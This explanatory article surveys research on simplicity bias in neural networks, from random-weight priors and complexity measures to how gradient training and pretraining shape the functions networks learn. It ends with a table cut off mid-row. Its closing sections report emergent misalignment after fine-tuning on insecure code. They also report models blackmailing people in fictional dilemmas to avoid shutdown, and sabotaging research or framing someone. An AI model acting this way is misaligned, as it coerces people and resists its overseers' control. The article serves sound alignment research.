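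If both weights come from the same distribution, the second is larger half the time. "Always 0" and "at least one input is 1" then each have probability ¼, and four other functions each have probability ⅛.

With seven inputs, the neuron's functions differ much more from functions chosen at random. About 96% of all functions output 1 for between 53 and 75 of the 128 patterns, but the neuron computes such a function only 18% of the time. It computes "always 0" once in 128 draws, compared with once in 2¹²⁸ for a function chosen at random.

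A threshold term drawn from a wide distribution strengthens the preference for constant outputs. Mingard and colleagues proved that adding ReLU layers also strengthens it in very wide networks. With enough layers, nearly all random networks of this kind compute "always 0" or "always 1".

The one exception they found is a single neuron with no threshold term whose inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Opposite input patterns give opposite outputs, so the neuron outputs 1 for exactly half of the patterns. Adding layers or a threshold term restores the usual bias.

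### Lopsided functions and simple functions

The theorem is about functions that give the same output for nearly every input, which we can call lopsided. A very lopsided function is fairly simple, because we can describe it by listing its few exceptions. But some simple functions aren't lopsided, such as "copy the last input", which outputs 1 for exactly 64 of the 128 input patterns, about as many as a typical patternless function.

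The preference for simple functions could therefore be just a side effect of a preference for lopsided ones. This is true of Fink's layered machines, where a rule's probability depends only on how many "happy" entries it has. To check whether it is also true of neurons, Mingard and colleagues looked only at functions that output 1 for exactly 64 patterns. The seven most common were the seven that copy a single input, so random neurons favour simple functions even among those that output 1 equally often.

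This second preference is less robust than the first. When the researchers drew weights uniformly from a fixed interval instead of from a Gaussian distribution, t was still evenly spread, as the theorem requires, but the preference for simple functions among those with the same t weakened.

Mingard and colleagues offer a conjectured explanation. A neuron computes a given function only if its weights meet certain conditions, such as the first weight being larger than the second and third combined. Complex functions typically require more conditions, and each added condition tends to shrink the region of weight space that meets them all.

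### Weakening the bias on purpose

If a network has a simplicity bias and generalises well, some other property of the network could be responsible for the good generalisation. Changing only the simplicity bias would be a better test of whether it is the cause, but this is difficult with ReLU neurons. Without threshold terms, doubling all the weights changes the size of the network's output but never its sign, so the function stays the same.

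In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues got around this by using tanh neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Larger weights push these neurons onto the flat parts of the curve, where they behave more like switches. Beyond a certain weight size, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs can then give unrelated outputs, and the simplicity bias weakens.

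The network had seven binary inputs and ten layers, and the standard deviation of its weights ranged from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but random networks mostly computed complex functions.

This is possible because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, while the probability of each one falls by less than half. If a function's probability falls as 2^(−0.8K), where K is its complexity, then functions with 100 more bits of complexity are together about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as the simpler functions, although each one is far less likely than any simpler one.

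The researchers then gave both versions the training task described earlier, with 64 patterns to learn and 64 to predict. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias made many more mistakes. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the network with the stronger bias learned functions simpler than the target. When the target was very complex, both did badly. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, Mingard and colleagues also reported that networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs generalised worse with larger weights or more layers.

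This is good evidence that the strength of the bias matters, because both networks can fit the same training examples perfectly. But the experiment does not completely isolate the prior, because training starts from the random weights, so larger weights also change the path that training takes. The researchers addressed this by predicting the complexity of the learned functions from the prior and the data alone, and the predictions captured the main trends.

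The bias may disappear deeper in the chaotic regime. Greg Yang and Hadi Salman found networks in which all functions seemed equally likely, which the 2019 paper attributes to settings far into that regime. But a prior can look uniform in a sample and still be strongly biased. In the tanh network with the largest weights, even the simplest functions have a probability of only about one in 30 trillion, so a sample of 100 million would almost certainly miss them.

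According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee dismissed the seven-input network as "extremely unrealistic". The authors replied that the network can compute all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, which is the problem they wanted to study. They also obtained very similar results in the limit of infinitely wide networks. Those results answer the objection to the network's width better than the objection to its small number of inputs, since a real image has thousands of pixels and nobody can list every function of them.

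### Dependence on architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared random networks built from different components in *Neural Redshift*. Each network took two numbers as input, so they could draw its function as a greyscale image. They measured complexity in three ways, including compression and how rapidly the image varied from place to place.

| Part of the network | What it does | Complexity of random networks |
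|---|---|---|
| ReLU | replaces negative totals with 0 | low at any depth or weight size |
| tanh, Gaussian or sine neurons | bend totals into a curve or wave | rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | rescales the signals in each layer | no longer depends on weight size |
| Residual connections | add a layer's input to its output | low at any depth |
| Gating | multiplies signals by one another | rises with depth and weight size |
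| Width | sets the number of neurons per layer | unaffected |

They also built a network with no preference for smooth functions. It adds up waves of many fixed frequencies, and the weights determine how much of each wave to include. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the network generalises so badly that it is practically useless.

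Simplicity bias is therefore not built into neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues suggest that the bias is common because researchers kept the designs that worked, and these happened to favour simple functions.

The simplicity-bias ceiling applies to individual functions, not to groups of them, so the noisy networks do not contradict it. Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of a typical random network, whereas Valle Pérez and colleagues looked at which functions came up most often. The results can differ, as they do for the tanh network with large weights, whose most probable functions are simple although its typical ones are complex.

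### Which functions count as simple?

The results also depend on the complexity measure. Lempel-Ziv complexity changes with the order in which the input patterns are listed. When they are in numerical order, "copy the last input" gives 0101…, which scores 21, while "copy the second-to-last input" gives 00110011…, which scores 28. The two functions are equally simple, since renumbering the inputs turns one into the other.

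Another common measure is sensitivity, which is the sum, over all inputs, of the probability that flipping that input changes the output. Constant functions have a sensitivity of 0, and copying one input has a sensitivity of 1. Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, so flipping any input changes its output. With seven inputs, it has the highest possible sensitivity, 7. A network biased toward low sensitivity would therefore be biased against parity, even though a short program can compute it.

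Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity, including Lempel-Ziv complexity, sensitivity and the length of the shortest logical formula. Random networks were less likely to compute more complex functions by every measure, so the broad result does not depend on which one is used, although the measures differed on individual functions. Trained networks also did better than chance on some targets with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv score, which suggests that networks use regularities that compression does not capture.

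*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that choosing the network with the smallest weights strongly favors functions with short programs. Smaller weights are also more probable under a Gaussian distribution. But a function's prior probability includes all the weight settings that compute it, not just the smallest, much as many programs besides the shortest can print the same string.

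### Transformers

Modern language models are transformers, which process text in pieces called tokens and use attention layers to combine information from different positions in the text. Attention increases the complexity of the functions transformers compute by multiplying signals together, while layer normalisation and residual connections keep complexity down.

Teney and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 random weights and had it generate 100 tokens from a single random starting token. On average over 1,000 such sequences, the text was fairly compressible. Replacing the model's usual neurons with ReLU made the text simpler still, while tanh or sine neurons made it more complex. This experiment measured the complexity of one sequence from each network, not of the whole function from prompts to continuations, so it is weaker evidence than the counts for seven-input networks.

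Most other evidence about transformers comes from trained ones. Satwik Bhattamishra and co-workers found that they tend to learn functions of lower sensitivity than LSTMs do, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, tested whether this helps when random errors have flipped some of the input bits in the training data. In one task, the networks had to learn the majority value of five particular bits out of 20, and the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. But transformers usually failed to learn random functions of a few bits.

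When input bits are noisy, a constant function can predict the correct output better than the true function does. Suppose the correct output is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25% chance of being flipped before the learner sees it. When the learner sees 111, the chance that the original bits were 111 is only 42% (0.75³), so its best guess is still 0. Always guessing 0 is right for 87.5% of the noisy examples, while applying the true function to the noisy bits is right for about 85.5%.

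A preference for simple functions makes this mistake more likely when the two options score about the same. Peters and colleagues constructed such cases and found that transformers settled on the wrong, simpler function. In the three-bit example, however, any learner that minimised its errors on noisy data would choose "always 0". The LSTMs also failed on noisy data despite their weaker bias, so removing the bias would not be enough to solve the problem.

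### Tasks that need complex functions

A simplicity bias helps only if the target is simple by the same standard. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this bias does not help. On more than 20 datasets, they used an algorithm to design the curve that each neuron applies to its summed input, choosing whichever curve generalised best.

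For sorting images into classes, the best curves were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled a smooth version of it that was already in wide use. On other tasks, the new curves helped much more:

- When the network had to predict the class number of an image as a quantity, instead of choosing a class, the new curves improved accuracy and the learned functions were more complex.
- On 16 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. The new curves closed the gap. In such data a small change, such as the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly.
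- On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single curve designed for all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

The best level of complexity varied even among the spreadsheet datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well on some of them. Accuracy also depended on more than complexity. On photographs of house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with the new curves reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. Two priors can therefore favour different functions that are equally simple.

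## Does gradient training find the functions that random sampling favours?

Common kinds of neural network tend to compute simple functions when their weights are random. But networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data, and gradient descent could easily favour other functions.

Researchers have proposed two competing explanations for why trained networks work on new inputs. According to the volume hypothesis, the main reason is the parameter-function map, and almost any method of fitting the training data will find a solution that generalises. The rival view is that gradient descent has its own bias and finds good solutions that random sampling would usually miss.

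Both views can be partly right. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes why networks with far more weights than training examples generalise at all from how to make them generalise somewhat better. The optimiser could matter little in explaining why they generalise at all but a lot in improving how well they do.

### Counting where training ends

The earlier example of a neuron with 27 weight settings illustrates the test. Of the 15 settings that fit the training data, 12 compute "always 0", so random sampling among them gives that function 80% of the time. If training from many random starts gave it much more or less often, the optimiser would be adding a bias.

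Mingard and colleagues made this comparison on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 images and then labelled 100 new images. Each pattern of 100 labels counted as a different function, so about 10³⁰ functions fit the training images perfectly.

The network was trained a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each time from different random weights, to estimate how often training finds each function. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data that left every training image correctly labelled. The probability of each function under random sampling couldn't be estimated by drawing weights, because almost no random setting fits 10,000 images. It was estimated instead from a million functions drawn from a Gaussian process fitted to the same images.

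The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten for the most common functions, although the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the results of both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the new images on average and the Gaussian process 1.61%, so SGD did not improve generalisation on this task.

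The two methods also agreed fairly well on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, with several kinds of network and several variants of SGD. But when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the MNIST training images random labels, the trained networks had an error rate of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the draws from the Gaussian process, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Wrong labels make the bias among the functions that fit the training data much weaker. Mingard and colleagues suggest that training favours the same functions as random sampling only when the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh the other influences on which function training finds.

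### What the Gaussian process assumes

The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, so Peleg and Hein (2024) argue in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the result does not apply to practical networks. In the infinite limit, the hidden layers do not learn new features from the data, and training changes only how the network combines its existing features. Real networks often learn features, so agreement on an easy task like MNIST may not carry over to tasks where learned features matter.

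In the main comparison, Mingard and colleagues also fitted the Gaussian process to the values −1 and +1, which is a stricter condition than getting the labels right. A network classifies an image correctly whenever its output is on the right side of zero, so drawing weights until the labels are right would accept many networks that only just separate the classes.

Mingard and colleagues found a similar match in their seven-input networks. When the simplicity bias in these networks was weaker, SGD did not make up for it, which is hard to explain if the optimiser supplies most of the bias.

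### Guess and Check

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled network weights directly. Their "Guess and Check" method draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. With few training examples, the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD.

The method is practical only for tiny datasets. A network that labelled two classes at random would fit 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries and 32 examples about once in four billion.

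Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks with each method. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang et al. had done, SGD reached an accuracy of 83.6% and Guess and Check 82.8%. When they used a standard initialization with smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of Guess and Check stayed the same, because rescaling the weights of a layer in these ReLU networks does not change the predicted labels.

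Peleg and Hein attribute the difference to when training stops. Large weights give large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the labels are right, and the weights hardly move after that. With smaller weights, training continues and pushes the boundary between the two classes further from the training images. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check, SGD nearly always improved the networks, even though they already fitted the data. In this experiment, the networks that generalised best were a small fraction of those that fitted the data, but SGD still found them.

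Stopping training early could help to explain why Mingard and colleagues saw so little effect of the optimiser, but the different results must also have another cause. When they continued some runs with Adagrad, a variant of SGD, for 64 passes after it had fitted the data, the probabilities still agreed closely.

Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. SGD did better in wider networks but Guess and Check generally did not, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse and SGD either worse or no better, which they attribute to the map from parameters to functions. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

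### Measuring volumes that are too small to sample

For larger datasets, researchers have borrowed the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics. It sorts weight settings into groups by their accuracy on the training and test data, and estimates how many settings are in each group:

1. Start with the same estimated size for every group.
2. Propose a small random change to the weights.
3. Always accept a move to a group with a smaller estimated size. Accept a move to a larger one with a probability equal to the current group's estimated size divided by the new group's.
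4. Raise the estimate for whichever group the walk is now in, and repeat.
5. When the walk has visited all groups about equally often, continue with smaller adjustments.

If one group has a thousand times as many settings as another, an ordinary random walk visits it about a thousand times as often. The algorithm can visit both equally often only by estimating that the larger group is a thousand times the size of the smaller one, which is the ratio we want to know.

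Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the method on a small network that classified points in a spiral pattern. Among settings that fit the training data, the most common kind had very high accuracy on new points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this work to networks with up to a million parameters. According to the published version (2026), networks with typical low-loss settings generally did better on new data than networks trained with methods such as SGD, especially if they were narrow. This is nearly the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found.

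### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the conflicting experiments used very different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used far more. To explore the range in between, Pakman's group trained and sampled networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes.

The networks were binary, with every weight either −1 or 1, so the number of possible settings was finite, although a network with 75,958 weights still has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ of them. Several random walks covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours, or nearly four weeks.

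The table gives the percentage of new images the basic network classified correctly. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training images.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

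The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider network, and trained each network in two ways, using either all the images at every step or small batches. As the number of training images grew from 30 to 300, the advantage shrank in all 12 comparisons. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew slightly or moderately in four. At 600 images, gradient training was still ahead by 5 to 14 points.

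Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, because two accuracies that both approach 100% must also approach each other. The random networks in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent on 30 digits and 2.2 times as many on 600. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So the gap narrowed by both measures on clothing, but only in percentage points on digits.

The amount of data may therefore explain much of the disagreement. With a few dozen examples, the settings that fit include many poor ones, so the optimiser's bias matters a great deal. With thousands, most of the settings that fit may be good, as in the work of Mingard and of Yang. But those studies also differed in their networks and sampling methods, and no one has tested a single set-up on training sets ranging from 30 to 10,000 examples. The effect of width was also inconsistent. Wider networks improved random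 sampling in five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons, but generally made no difference in Peleg and Hein's.

### Why data should help random sampling

Pakman and colleagues describe a simple argument for why random sampling improves with data. Suppose randomly drawn weights compute the true function with probability p. Guess and Check then needs at most 1/p tries on average, however many training examples there are, because the true function always fits. It is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions. Standard learning theory limits the error of a function that was chosen from such a list and fits n examples to roughly

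ln(1/p) / n

apart from a term that depends on how confident we want to be. If p is one in a million, the limit is 46% for 30 examples, which is almost useless for a choice between two labels, and 2.3% for 600. For real images p may be far smaller, so the number of examples needed would be larger.

This argument also shows why the volume hypothesis is incomplete without simplicity bias. Whether a solution generalises depends on the true function, which cannot be determined from the volumes alone. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat large volumes of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

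Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved a stronger result for a more restricted case. Suppose a network has d weights, and the settings that compute the true function exactly form a surface with D dimensions. Once there are

d − D + 1

training examples, a random setting that fits them computes the true function with probability 1. Each new example generally removes one dimension from the set of wrong settings that still fit, until none of any size is left. For a network with 1,000 weights and a 900-dimensional surface of correct settings, 101 examples are enough. Extra weights do no harm if they add as much to D as to d.

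The theorem requires exact numerical outputs without noise, a network that can compute the true function, and smooth neurons, which excludes ReLU. A class label provides much less information than an exact number, so the result does not directly cover the image experiments. The theorem still shows that random sampling can generalise perfectly without an optimiser.

### The volume around a trained network

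Another approach is to measure how far a trained network's weights can change before its behaviour changes. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* introduced an early version of this measurement. It also found that 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods all generalised far better than a linear model, which again suggests that the choice of optimiser is secondary.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) improved the method in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. For many random directions, they measure the distance r at which the network's outputs have changed by a set amount. If the network has n weights, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of rⁿ. With only 1,000 weights, a direction that is 10% longer than another counts about 10⁴¹ times as much. A small random sample will almost certainly miss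 the longest directions, so the simple average can underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that common optimisers already store.

Pythia 31M is a small language model with about 31 million weights. The chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves nearly the same way has been estimated at one in 10^360,000,000, which averages to a factor of several hundred billion per weight.

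They also compared two image networks, one of which they had "poisoned" by training it to do badly on some extra images while still fitting the normal ones. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But it had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume became the smaller one only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false. Inside a valley of the loss, gradient descent moves down the steep directions faster than the flat ones, so the weights don't spread out as they would under the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose favour a weaker form, in which the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume. Comparing a few volumes cannot establish this, and they do not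 know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

### Good solutions with small volumes

The solutions with the most volume do not always generalize best. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured their volumes using only a small part of it. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images classified about 98% of new images correctly, compared with about 68% for one trained on 60. The better network also fits those 60 images, so training on them could in principle have found it. But its volume, measured by fit to those 60 images alone, was much smaller than the worse network's.

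This supports the idea that training finds large regions, but contradicts the idea that large regions always generalise best. Adding data shrinks the regions at different rates. Those that give wrong answers on the new images soon stop fitting the data, so a region that was once relatively small can become the largest one left.

The pattern held for several image datasets. But on a spiral classification task and on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), networks trained on larger datasets sometimes had more volume than those trained on the smaller one. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions might together have more volume than one large region. That would reconcile the volume hypothesis with these results, but it would also make the hypothesis hard to test by measuring the volume around single networks.

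Grokking poses the same difficulty. When a network learned modular arithmetic, the volume around it shrank steadily as its accuracy on new examples rose. Yet *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that typical weight settings with a low training loss have a particularly large advantage in systems that show grokking. Both findings can be true if each good solution occupies a small volume but there are very many of them.

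### Does training resemble evolution?

Mingard and colleagues compare their findings to the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution. Their training runs stop at the first function that fits the training data, much as a population may settle on the first useful phenotype that appears, and neither process has to reach equilibrium.

The alternative is to compare training with free energy, which describes equilibrium. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that this would be appropriate if the noise from SGD's random batches were constant, equally strong in all directions and of the right size. SGD would then eventually sample from the Bayesian posterior. In practice the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and reaching equilibrium could take far too long.

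But the arrival of the frequent does not exactly match gradient training either, because a gradient depends on the local slope, which may lead away from a large region. Suppose a network has a single weight, drawn evenly between 0 and 100. Function A fits the data when the weight is between 0 and 10, and function B fits when it is between 60 and 61. Random sampling among the settings that fit gives A 10 times out of 11. Suppose also that the loss has one peak, at 20, and slopes down towards both regions. Gradient descent then reaches A only from starting points below 20, so it finds B 80% of the time.

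A solution's basin of attraction is the range of starting points that lead to it. Mingard and colleagues expect larger regions to have larger basins when volumes differ by many orders of magnitude. This is plausible and fits their finding that the agreement weakened when they randomised labels, but it has not been proved. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* describes a possible exception, in which the optimiser lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a solution that does not generalise. The paper compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass.

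Gradient training can also find functions that random sampling never would, as long as the gradient leads to them. The odds of drawing Pythia 31M at random are one in 10^360,000,000, but training reached it through a long series of small improvements. Selection could similarly reach the rare beetle-like biomorph if every step was useful.

### The size of the steps

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, adds a preference for less steep valleys that volume does not capture. In a valley where the loss is ½hw², with h measuring its steepness, the slope at w is hw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. If η is 0.1 and h is 5, each step halves the distance to the bottom. If h is 30, each step overshoots and doubles the distance, and the network leaves the valley. The network can settle only in valleys where h is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

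The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research that attributes a preference for flatter solutions to such instabilities. A valley's volume depends on its width in every direction, but one steep direction is enough to make the network leave it. A network can therefore be more likely to stay in one region than in another of the same volume.

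When Mingard and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with an optimiser called Adam, the average error was 1.1% with batches of 32 images and 2.7% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.1%. These differences matter to engineers, but they are small compared with the 50% error of a function chosen at random from those that fit the training data. In another test, a calculation that approximates very wide networks trained with infinitely small steps missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs. Its average error was similar to that of SGD, so two methods can generalise similarly well without favouring the same functions.

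### What no one has tested at scale

The direct comparisons between training and random sampling all use small tasks. Guess and Check uses at most a few dozen examples, and Pakman and colleagues' largest network had about 152,000 binary weights. Mingard and colleagues used up to 45,000 training examples, but could distinguish functions only by their labels on 100 or fewer new examples, because the number of possible functions doubles with each added example. Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume around one trained network, Pythia 31M, which is tiny by current standards, but did not test whether training favours larger volumes.

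These experiments also use a fixed set of examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its own actions, so its current behaviour determines which examples it sees next. An action it never tries cannot earn a reward, even if many weight settings would produce it. We might therefore expect the starting behaviour to matter more than in image classification, but none of the experiments above measures this.

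Scherlis and Belrose propose testing this more directly by estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. This volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. Comparing it with the volume of the final weights would show whether more training runs end in larger regions, including in networks too large to train a million times.

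## How does pretraining change what fine-tuning finds?

Most of the frequencies discussed so far come from drawing genotypes or weights at random from the whole map. But a mutation always starts from an existing genotype, and language model training often starts from an existing network. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. The result of fine-tuning may depend more on which functions are common near the pretrained weights than on which are common across all of weight space.

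### What a single mutation can reach

The earlier calculation of discovery times used φ, the probability that a mutation produces a particular new phenotype. This probability depends on the starting point. *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness* (2015) reports that φ generally rises with the new phenotype's overall frequency in models of RNA, protein folding and self-assembling tiles.

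From a particular starting point, a rarer output can still be easier to reach than a more common one. In the four-digit map with the stop signal "11", the output 11 is four times as frequent as 1011. But from 0011, one of the four possible mutations gives 1011 and none gives 11.

Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a version of the simplicity-bias ceiling that takes the starting phenotype into account:

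P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(y|x) − b)

P(x→y) is the probability that a random mutation turns phenotype x into phenotype y. The conditional complexity K̃(y|x) is the extra information needed to describe y to someone who already has x. Its estimated value is the measured complexity of the two strings joined together, minus that of x alone.

Take x = 0010111011010001, which has a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 24. Reading forwards only, three possible values of y score as follows:

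| y | Complexity on its own | Complexity given x |
|---|---|---|
| 0010111011010001 (a copy of x) | 24 | 11 |
| 0101010101010101 | 12 | 11 |
| 1111001100000101 | 24 | 21 |

Given the starting point x, a complex string that matches x is as easy to describe as a simple repeating pattern. The upper bound on probability is therefore high both for simple outputs and for outputs that resemble x.

Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on five maps, using two complexity measures for one of them. For each starting phenotype, they checked whether transitions became rarer as conditional complexity rose, whether the ceiling fell exponentially, and whether the theory predicted its slope. The table gives the share of starting phenotypes that passed each test and all earlier ones.

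| Map | Rarer with complexity | Exponential ceiling | Correct slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circadian clock | 95% | 75% | 47% |
| Gene network (random table) | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Seal teeth, counting cusps | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| Seal teeth, counting surface patches | 92% | 76% | 51% |
| Self-assembling tiles | 39% | 11% | 3% |
| Simple protein folding | 49% | 23% | 22% |

The gene-network map multiplies the genotype by a random table like the one described earlier, and likewise has no simplicity bias overall. Transitions from most of its phenotypes still became rarer as conditional complexity increased, although the average correlation was weak (−0.21). This is probably because one mutation changes only one term in each sum, so many digits of the output stay the same. A map can therefore favour outputs close to the starting point without favouring simple outputs overall.

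The bound applies only to one or a few mutations. After many mutations the genotype is effectively random, and the ordinary ceiling applies again.

### Describing a behaviour to a pretrained model

A complete description of a ruthless character, including how it lies, flatters and sabotages, would be very long for a computer with no information about people. A pretrained language model has learned from many stories about such characters, so "act like a villain" may be nearly enough. A narrower rule, such as "write insecure code but be honest about everything else", needs an extra condition. The broad trait may therefore have the shorter description given the model, even though it changes more of the model's behaviour.

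This is an analogy, because the bound concerns random mutations and gradient steps are not random. But if the analogy holds, we can use Bayesian reasoning to see how much evidence fine-tuning needs. Suppose the broad trait has a prior probability of 10⁻³ and the narrow rule 10⁻⁶, and each training example favours the narrow rule by a factor of e^0.01, or about 1%. The number of examples needed to make them equally probable is

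ln(1,000) / 0.01 ≈ 690

After 100 examples, the broad trait is still about 370 times as probable as the narrow rule, but after 1,000 the narrow rule is about 22 times as probable as the broad trait. If different pretraining had made the broad trait ten times as probable at the start, the number of examples needed for the narrow rule to catch up would rise only to about 920.

Examples that contradict the broad trait shift the odds toward the narrow rule much faster. If the narrow rule always gives a particular honest answer and the broad trait gives it one time in ten, three such answers cancel the factor of 1,000. Examples that fit both equally well don't change the odds, however many there are.

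### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model can endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Emergent misalignment fits the example above because a training set of only insecure code contains no honest answers to ordinary questions.

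Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using new sets of harmful examples. They also produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a grid of weights. For a 5,000 by 5,000 grid, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

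So the change from a helpful model to a broadly misaligned one has a fairly short description, given the original model. This does not show that the broad trait is easier to describe than the narrow rule, because a similar adapter might be enough for the narrow rule too.

Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions more directly in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team used measures of efficiency and stability and found that models reach the general solution much more easily.

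Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrow solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They wanted a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they scored more of the models' answers, and they found no clear example. This suggests that a narrow solution is hard to reach by changing the learning rate, although all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space.

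### Changing the pretraining data

Testing whether pretraining affects the later spread of misalignment requires changing the pretraining data. Askin and colleagues did this with a small model and an artificial language. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither was harmful. Training had three stages:

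1. Pretrain the model on a mixture of the two kinds of answer.
2. Train it to give the aligned answer in every task and topic.
3. Fine-tune it on the misaligned answer in one task and one topic.

They then measured how much more often the model gave the misaligned answer on other topics. On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled this increase, from about 7 to 15 percentage points. On the easiest task, the increase stayed between 15 and 18 points.

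Pretraining therefore influenced the later spread on the hard task even though the second stage had taught the opposite answer. The artificial language allowed Askin and colleagues to control every stage, but its "misaligned" answers have no connection to a malicious character. A 2026 study using real text by Tice and co-workers, cited by Zhang and colleagues, similarly found that what a model learns about AI in pretraining continues to influence its behaviour.

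### Alignment training that carries over

Fine-tuning is also used to make models behave well. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes blackmailed people in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training. Most of that training consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model could use tools. They think the model fell back on its "pretraining prior", including what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

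They first trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the tests, using responses that avoided the bad action. The table shows how often the model still misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
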